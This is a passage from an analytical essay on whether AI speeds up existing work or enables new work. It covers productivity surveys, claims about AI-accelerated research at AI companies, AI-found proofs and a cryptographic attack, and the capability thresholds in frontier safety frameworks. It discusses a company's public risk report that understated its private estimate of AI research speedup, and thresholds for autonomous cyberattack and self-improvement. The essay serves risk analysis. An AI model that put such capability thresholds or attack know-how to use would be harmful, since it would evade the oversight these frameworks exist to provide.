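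One remedy is to count how many people finish instead of timing them. Researchers could set problems at or beyond the limit of what people can do alone, give groups with and without AI the same generous budget, and record which problems each group solves. If none of 50 people without AI succeed and 20 of 50 with AI do, that is good evidence that AI gives people like them a new capability. It doesn't prove that the task was impossible before, since a true success rate of 6% would still produce no successes among 50 people about 5% of the time. The choice of participants also matters, because if they could have hired an expert to solve the problem for a reasonable fee, AI has only made the work cheaper.

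METR's second trial accidentally produced a little evidence of this kind. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This makes speed harder to estimate, because an abandoned task has no completion time. It would be a result in a study of new capabilities, provided that the researchers asked why the developer had stopped, since developers may leave a task unfinished because they find it tedious or because they cannot do it.

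Another experiment that METR lists as an option would assign AI by person instead of by task and let people choose what to work on. Over several weeks, the group with AI might attempt projects that nobody in the other group would consider, and judges could compare the results without knowing who had used AI. METR expects this design to solve part of the problem of withheld tasks, but to make it even harder to recruit people willing to go without AI. The results would also be less precise because the experiment would compare people, and METR's second trial had only 57 developers but more than 800 tasks. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to follow the rules.

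Researchers can also track output. Demirer and colleagues do this on a large scale by counting projects, releases and apps, and theirs is the closest of these studies to a test for new products. But a total counts a copy of an existing app the same as something no one had built before. A more precise test would take a sample of the new releases and ask independent programmers what each would have cost to make without AI, and whether anyone had already offered something similar. For research, the equivalent is a dated list of discoveries. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of this kind in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the rate of discovery had risen.

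## What workers, executives and AI companies report

Output counts rarely show whether someone would have done the work without AI. Researchers can ask the people who did it, and since 2025 they have asked engineers, chatbot users and company executives. AI companies have also begun to publish figures about their own research. The results depend heavily on what each question counts as a gain.

### Two answers from the same executives

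Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They collected 603 responses between 11 November and 16 December 2025, and another 145 by mid-January. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million.

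They measured the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They asked by what percentage AI had changed output per worker, with answers in bands such as 1% to 5%, which they counted as 3%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue.

| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
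| Revenue per worker, from the answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably exists because better work takes time to increase sales, and because revenue does not yet reflect improvements in quality. They note that in all four sectors studied, the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the revenue gain they expected for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the gap is 1.2 percentage points in both years. A delay would produce that pattern while gains are growing, but so would executives consistently overestimating AI's gains by about a point.

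The smaller figure comes from the same executives, so it is not an independent measurement either. Their past forecasts of total sales have been accurate, which is reassuring, but company accounts do not show how much of those sales is due to AI. On this measure, at least three-quarters of the firms had no revenue gain per worker from AI in 2025.

Real time savings can also fail to raise revenue per worker. If an accounts department closes the books in three days instead of five, revenue per worker stays the same unless the firm sells more or employs fewer people. The executives reported little effect on headcount or costs, so workers may have used some of the time that AI saved in 2025 to work more carefully or at a slower pace.

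The survey also has some evidence on whether firms gained more from efficiency or from new products. Executives at firms that had invested in AI rated their reasons for doing so from 0 (not a reason) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency averaged 2.9, the highest of any reason, and new or better products averaged 2.3. Baslandze and colleagues then compared firms that considered a reason very or extremely important with those that did not, controlling for sector and the other reasons. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

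| Reason for investing | Reported gain, 2025 | Revenue gain, 2025 | Reported gain, 2026 | Revenue gain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production efficiency | +1.1 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| New or better products | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.1 |

Firms that wanted efficiency believed they had become more productive in 2025, but this did not appear in their revenue per worker. Firms that wanted new products or more customers had higher revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of efficiency, because a firm can pass its savings on to customers through lower prices. A firm can also win customers from its rivals without adding anything to the economy. The results therefore don't establish that AI brings benefits sooner when firms do new things with it. The comparisons also explain only 6% of the variation in revenue gains in 2025, and the category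 "new or better products" includes small improvements to old ones.

### Work that people would not have done

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

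These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the reported gain was work that people would otherwise have skipped. Someone who would have done 100 units of work without Claude now does 150. Claude helps with 59% of the 150, or about 89 units, and the person would otherwise have skipped 27% of those, or about 24 units. The other 26 extra units are presumably work the person would have done later. On this reading, about half of the gain was work that people had not thought worth their time or could not do.

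Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude was enabling "qualitatively new kinds of work", but the 27% figure does not show whether it was. Most of the examples staff gave were interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would have cost too much to do by hand. By the reservation price test, most of this work was newly affordable. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface with Claude and said this would otherwise have been impossible. The ability was new for the engineer, but Anthropic could have given the job to someone who builds interfaces.

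Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* measured productivity by how much more people got done in the same time. By that measure, a dashboard that nobody badly wanted counts as much as an urgent repair of the same size. Respondents were not anonymous, and about half had answered an open invitation on the company's chat system, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% replied. Claude has also improved a great deal since the survey, so the 27% is probably out of date.

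In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives a more striking example of work that would otherwise have gone undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Even at $1 million a year, that labour would have cost $4 million, which Anthropic could easily have paid. It had not fixed the errors, so it either valued the fixes at less than $4 million or had better uses for its engineers.

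In surveys, AI users report new abilities at least as often as faster work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations reported the largest gains, most often because they could do new tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude survey*, 48% of those who described a specific effect on their productivity named a wider range of skills, and 40% named speed. All respondents were Claude users, so the survey leaves out people who tried AI and gave up. In OpenAI's 2025 report on business customers, *The State of Enterprise AI*, 75% of about 9,000 surveyed workers said they could now complete tasks they previously could not.

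Answers like these show what is new to the person answering, which matters more for forecasts of jobs than for forecasts of scientific progress. In Anthropic's usage records, people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers, judging by evidence such as passing tests. A lawyer who writes a working program with Claude can do something new, but law firms could always hire programmers. People outside software probably attempt easier programs, so similar success rates do not mean that Claude makes them as capable as engineers.

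METR's (2026) survey about AI use in March 2026 asked, in three different forms, how much AI tools raised the value of what people produced. It also asked how much money people would want in exchange for giving the tools up. People can account for both faster work and extra work in the price they name without listing either. The payment was hypothetical, though, and people who have used AI every day for a year may no longer know how they would manage without it.

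### What AI companies say about their own research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its main programs, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

The poll asked people about "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", so it left out work they took on only because of AI, which Anthropic's 2025 study had tried to measure. The fourfold figure is therefore an estimate of a pure efficiency multiplier, similar to the gain on the work that used to fill the engineer's day in METR's example. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because the programmers in METR's first trial thought they were working faster when they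 were actually slower.

Estimates differ on how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress through such gains would take a gain roughly ten times larger than it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making all researchers about five times as fast would be enough, and that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect transformative AI far sooner. In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, so a fourfold gain in effective labour would make progress 2.1 times as fast without any additional chips. For Anthropic's claim to hold, that power would have to be only about 0.19, and extra labour would then add little to progress without more computing power.

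Some of Anthropic's other figures concern ability instead of speed. The company gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers who worked on it for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But they worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as the two researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it.

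Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models improved, but it does not show whether Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's overall, because Anthropic picked the moments by how well the researcher had done.

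Outsiders have examined Anthropic's data closely only once. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so readers cannot check most of the reasons for the conclusion.

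One reason to distrust AI companies' figures is that a company selling coding tools benefits if its own staff seem four times as productive. Safety rules can create the opposite incentive, because a high figure may oblige the company to take precautions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

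The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a firm public statement that the company was below 2 was misleadingly precise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

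Other companies have disclosed less. METR has praised the data in the documents released with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but noted that companies could release much more. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that almost all public evidence on the automation of AI research depends on what companies choose to release. A company can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing, and the public may never learn why.

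### Shares of a changing list

Measuring how much AI research AI performs requires a list of research tasks. Favaro and Wright (2026) catalogued 378 categories of them. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, rated how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5, and asked readers to report any it had missed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular disclosures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. In the first figure Anthropic reported for the AI-led share, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

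A share of 26% could come about in very different ways. If researchers used to do 100 tasks a month and Claude takes over 26 of them, the researchers have time for other work. But if the researchers still do all 100 and Claude adds 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, which is also 26%. The first case is automation and the second is extra work, perhaps of little value. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects that such shares ignore how AI changes the work a company does. Tadepalli's model avoids this problem by assuming a fixed list of tasks, but a company that measures its actual work cannot hold the list fixed.

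Surveys of users have the same difficulty. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a survey of about 9,700 people. About 33% thought AI could do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60% to 90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job. The headline is too strong, because 51% put the share at 30% or more and only 18% put it at 60% or more. The answers also refer to respondents' present jobs, so someone whose job AI will change completely by next year cannot include the new part.

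A task catalogue has no row for tasks that do not exist yet. If AI made a new kind of experiment possible, people would probably file it under the nearest existing category, where it would look like more of the same work. Researchers could avoid this by updating the catalogue every year, keeping the old versions, and counting the new rows.

### New job titles

The economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on its forms. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. New titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions improved what workers could produce, but inventions that replaced workers' tasks had no such effect.

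The measure's main advantage is that nobody has to judge whether AI made them faster or guess what they would have done without it. It also provides a baseline from which any effect of AI would have to be distinguished. If job titles changed at a steady rate, a little over 1% of employment moved into new ones each year, so four or five percent would have done so between late 2022 and late 2026 even without AI.

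But a new title does not always mean new work. "Sommelier" entered the index only in recent decades, although restaurants had employed wine waiters long before. The index also records new titles only after enough people have used them. Surveys with broad categories would miss new titles. The question for the financial executives offered only four types of worker. They expected the share of routine clerical workers in their firms to fall by about two percentage points by 2028, and the share of skilled technical workers to rise by 1.35 points.

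Job titles also miss any new work that AI does by itself, because the census records only people's jobs. An AI system could discover drugs by a method no chemist could follow, yet add no title to the index. Conversely, a new title can describe work, such as early data entry, that adds no new capability to the economy.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, including code written, sales closed and contracts processed. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees took on "meta-work", such as building tools to display what the agents were doing and monitoring chains of agents. If meta-work becomes an occupation, the census will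 eventually record a new job title, whether the agents are doing existing work, such as processing contracts, or work that no company could do before.

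## Discoveries made by AI in mathematics and cryptography

Surveys and job titles rarely show whether anyone could have done a piece of work without AI. Open problems are better evidence, because mathematicians and cryptographers keep track of what nobody has solved, who has tried and how far they got. A discovery by AI can prove that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, like a medical case report on one patient.

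In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which paired a large language model with a program that scored its suggestions, beat the best known constructions for a problem in combinatorics. In January 2025 a sceptic could still credit that result to the search instead of the model and claim that no innovation had ever come from a large language model, though this required a narrow reading of "innovation". In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems, when it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. He later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

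In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjectured answer to the unit distance problem, which he had posed 80 years earlier. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like this an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

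AI may make a discovery by speeding up work that experts could already do, or by doing something they could not. To tell which, it helps to ask whether experts could have made the discovery with more time, whether they had tried and failed, and whether it uses a method new to the field. If experts only needed a few more months, AI saved labour and at most made the result affordable. If many capable people had tried for years and failed, more funding probably would not have produced the result soon. A new method may be worth more than the result it was invented for, because people can use it on other problems.

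### Tao's assessment in early 2026

In a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the 1,100 or so problems that Erdős left, and that some 600 were still open. He said mathematicians had neglected almost all of the 50. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and nobody had written up a serious attempt. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result from another paper. Solutions by AI alone came in a burst of about a month and then stopped, although three separate efforts had tried leading models on every problem. In systematic sweeps, the success rate per problem was 1% or 2%.

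Tao compared AI to machines that can jump two metres high, in the dark, among walls of unknown height. They reach the top of the low walls, including some that people had missed. But they cannot get partway up a high wall, hold on and jump again from there, which is how mathematicians make most of their progress. Cunningham and Shetty cite the comparison in support of their apple-picking model. Tao expected each big advance in models to bring a few more problems within reach. He also expected an AI to occasionally solve a prestigious problem by luck, using an approach everyone else had missed, but to fail 98% or 99% of the time when people then tried it on their own favourite problems.

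His account of his own papers fits the upper and lower limits that Cunningham and Whitfill derived for the value of speeding up a task. The papers he writes now would take him five times as long without AI, because they have more code, more pictures and deeper literature searches. Even with AI, a paper like the ones he wrote in 2020 would take him nearly as long as it did then, and he still does the hardest part with pen and paper.

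### 4,000 problems, 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Other counts of the results range from 377 (Quanta Magazine, repeated in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026) to 706 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

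According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so people did little on most of them beyond choosing the problem and asking. The success rate was about 9%, several times what Tao described in March, but it includes partial progress and is for a different list of problems.

The number of problems attempted, 4,000, matters as much as the number solved, 372. Suppose that any competent specialist could solve a particular tenth of open problems with three months' work on each, but nobody has spent the three months. A machine no better than such a specialist would solve 400 of 4,000 problems without any idea beyond an ordinary specialist's reach. People could have done the same, but they would have had to spend three months on every problem, because nobody knows in advance which tenth is easy. That is 1,000 years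 of work, or $150 million at $150,000 a year.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, put the tokens needed to find the solutions to an earlier batch of problems at roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure could cover all ten problems together, but Willison (2026) took it to mean each one, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If each of the 4,000 attempts in October had cost $2,000, the total would be $8 million, or about $21,500 for each problem solved or advanced, which would pay a mathematician for roughly seven weeks. On these assumptions, AI did the work for about a twentieth of the human price, and most of the results were newly affordable.

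Researchers can avoid hiding failures by choosing the problems before testing a system. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken nearly six years of expert work.

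In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge that gave AI one week to solve ten problems from their unpublished research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the model probably solved at least five, after OpenAI withdrew its claim to a sixth. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, so First Proof could show AI matching experts but not surpassing them.

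The 372 October problems have different histories, so the three questions about expert time, failed attempts and new methods have no single answer for the whole set. OpenAI chose its ten August problems because their main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. But a problem may go that long without progress because many attempts failed or because few people tried. The number of earlier papers that try to solve a problem is a better guide to past effort than the problem's age.

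About 45% of the October papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Checks like this make a 9% success rate useful.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review but had not yet been deployed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a cut from 128 bits to 64 divides that work by about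 18 billion billion. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Experts had tried and failed to break HAWK, and the designers of a standard treat such failures as the main evidence that a scheme is safe. But the US standards agency, NIST, began the competition with 40 candidates, and cryptographers examined them alongside their other work. Two years of review may have included only a few months of hard work on any one scheme. The $100,000 would pay a specialist earning $300,000 a year for four months, and a good specialist would quite plausibly have found the same weakness in that time. If so, AI made a thorough review cheaper and much faster. It would then be a multiplier for NIST, which could have paid for that review, and a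 new capability for a small team that could not.

The researcher guided Claude's work. Willison quotes a prompt that includes the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so Claude had apparently offered easier findings first. The prompt shows what the researcher wanted, but it is poor evidence that the attack was a new method. Better evidence would be other cryptographers using the idea against related schemes, since an attack that exploits a quirk of HAWK's design adds little to the field. The $100,000 is also the cost of a successful attack, and a fair estimate of the cost of breaking a scheme would include any schemes that Claude failed to break. An attacker with the same result would have had good reason to keep it secret.

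### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest cable layout that joins a group of towns. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether an algorithm can always find one in linear time, with the work growing only in proportion to the number of possible links. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was the model 6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

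Experts had already tried to find a linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found an algorithm that uses no randomness. Its running time exceeds linear by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, though they couldn't determine its running time.

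This makes it hard to argue that the problem was solved because it had been neglected. Leading specialists had worked on it for years and had come very close to the answer. It is unclear whether they would have finished with more time, but after more than twenty years without a solution, hiring another specialist for six months would have been unlikely to solve it. The main ideas were at least new to this problem, though it is too early to know whether they will help with others.

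The discovery is new to humanity, but it saves almost no computer time for someone who has to connect towns. Chazelle's algorithm was already nearly linear. If the new algorithm works only by comparing the costs of links, as the classic form of the question requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm had been running in linear time since 2002, though nobody could prove it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

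In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, except a well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any size stays as close to its expected value as possible. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and that people announce proofs every year, almost all of them wrong. A $1 million prize for a proof was first offered in 2000.

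In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but about three months later Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found.

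Alpöge traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related question about curves in finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number *N* of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated *m* times at each point. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *m* · *N* ≤ *d*. *N* is therefore at most *d*/*m*, and for a given *d*, more repeats give a tighter limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

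Claude proposed imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, it suggested a chain of √*X* links, or a thousand links for numbers up to a million. Alpöge said this step would astonish other mathematicians the most.

Alpöge had studied for this problem since he was a student. He had noticed how two quite different ideas fitted together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation for the primes. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline covers six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could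 not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but thought both surely contributed. Outsiders don't know what the computing cost, so they cannot compare it with the cost of the HAWK attack.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to post. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, that still assumes thirteen steps without proof. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November.

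Experts had tried harder and failed for longer here than in any of the other cases. It is still unclear whether they would have succeeded with more time, because Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, which became public on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Forecasts do little to settle the question, because they already allowed for AI. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 shortly before the announcement, and Tao had guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

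The proof relies heavily on existing theory. Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in its area. But Tao had also told Patel that hardly any problem is now solved without past literature. In papers for the top journals, existing methods typically solve about 80% of the problem, and someone has to invent a technique for the rest. By that standard, the chain of theta lifts is a new method.

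### Whether AI still clears only the easiest problems

Tao was right that better models would solve more problems. His March description fits most of the October results well, and OpenAI still posted nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. But the year's results disproved the claim that AI solves only the easiest problems. Mathematicians had neglected most of the 50 Erdős problems, but not minimum spanning trees or the Riemann hypothesis.

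The argument draws on much of modern number theory and runs to 17 million lines, so these problems were not solved by an overlooked shortcut either. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's model settled the prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was the first time AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster then proved a stronger version with AI, and Tao described their general strategy as one that experts had expected to work. Here AI seems to have supplied a great deal of skilled labour for a plan that people already had, which makes the proof look more like the work of an efficiency multiplier than the Riemann proof does.

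Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, answers the objection that AI companies try everything and then announce whatever they solved. He says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The Millennium list supports his answer. Mathematicians drew it up in 2000 with no thought of what would suit a language model, six of its seven problems were open when 2026 began, and AI had a part in solving at least two of them by the end of November. That success rate is much higher than 1% or 2%, but the sample is tiny, and companies put far more effort into these problems than a single prompt.

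Tao's point about partial progress has held up better. He told Patel that an AI forgets what it has done as soon as a session ends, so it cannot build on its own failures. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is an argument from OpenAI's October release, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. Another company's model built on that partial progress, but a person made the connection after reading the first model's argument. This worked because OpenAI had published the manuscript. Forecasts that expect AI discoveries to build on one another should account for who reads them.

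### What these cases cannot show about the economy

All four cases come from fields where success is fairly easy to recognise, unlike in most jobs. The problems were famous for reasons that have little to do with money. Two months before stronger results overtook the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) explained that a solution would not radically change weather or climate modelling, because engineers and forecasters already know what their methods can and cannot do. Number theorists had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so anyone with a practical use for it was already using it. By Hulten's theorem, even a huge improvement in pure mathematics hardly affects productivity directly, because mathematics has so little weight in national output. The HAWK attack has the most obvious practical value of the four, because it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

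Williams suggests that the ability behind these results may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that an AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that AI became superhuman at research before it could act on its own across the ordinary world, although companies were training their models for both. If mathematical ability automatically brought the ability to act independently, one would expect the two to have arrived closer together.

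Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. That would exclude much of the economy but include the part that the fast forecasts depend on. Williams thinks proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves models, but says nobody knows whether it will speed up that work. A proof cannot answer that question, because mathematics does not need the experiments that may hold back AI research.

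## Which kind of change matters more for severe harm

A model that can break a signature scheme may also be able to break into a bank, so AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities. Several have published safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take once a model has certain abilities. In each framework, the company has to decide whether making known attacks cheaper and faster is as worrying as enabling attacks that nobody could carry out before.

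OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of change. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said a model has High capability if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

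| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training real help in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
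| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed |

The High column mostly describes efficiency multipliers and the Critical column mostly describes new capabilities, but there are exceptions. A model that made a pathogen without human help would count as Critical even if the pathogen was already known. Human experts already find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the main new element in the cyber threshold is that the model works without human guidance. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI treats a fivefold speedup alone as an unprecedented danger. A model qualifies if it helps OpenAI make a step as large as the one between o1 and o3, two of its earlier models, in about four weeks instead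 of about 20, and keeps up that pace for several months.

Something similar applies to OpenAI's rule for which dangers to track. They have to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same kind of attacker. A familiar attack at a hundredth of the old price can therefore be net new. This criterion is close to the reservation price test.

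OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), for California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It sorts dangers into three tiers, and in biology and cybersecurity the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical. But its definition of severe harm starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When OpenAI published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in November it was still rating models as High or Critical.

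The difference in definition affects how much multipliers matter. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage without AI. A model that made such attacks more common would easily pass the lower threshold. To pass the higher one, it would have to make a single attack at least ten times worse or cause many such attacks. Neither document is designed for harm spread across many small incidents. Ten million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $10 billion in total, but none would be close to a $1 billion incident.

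### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

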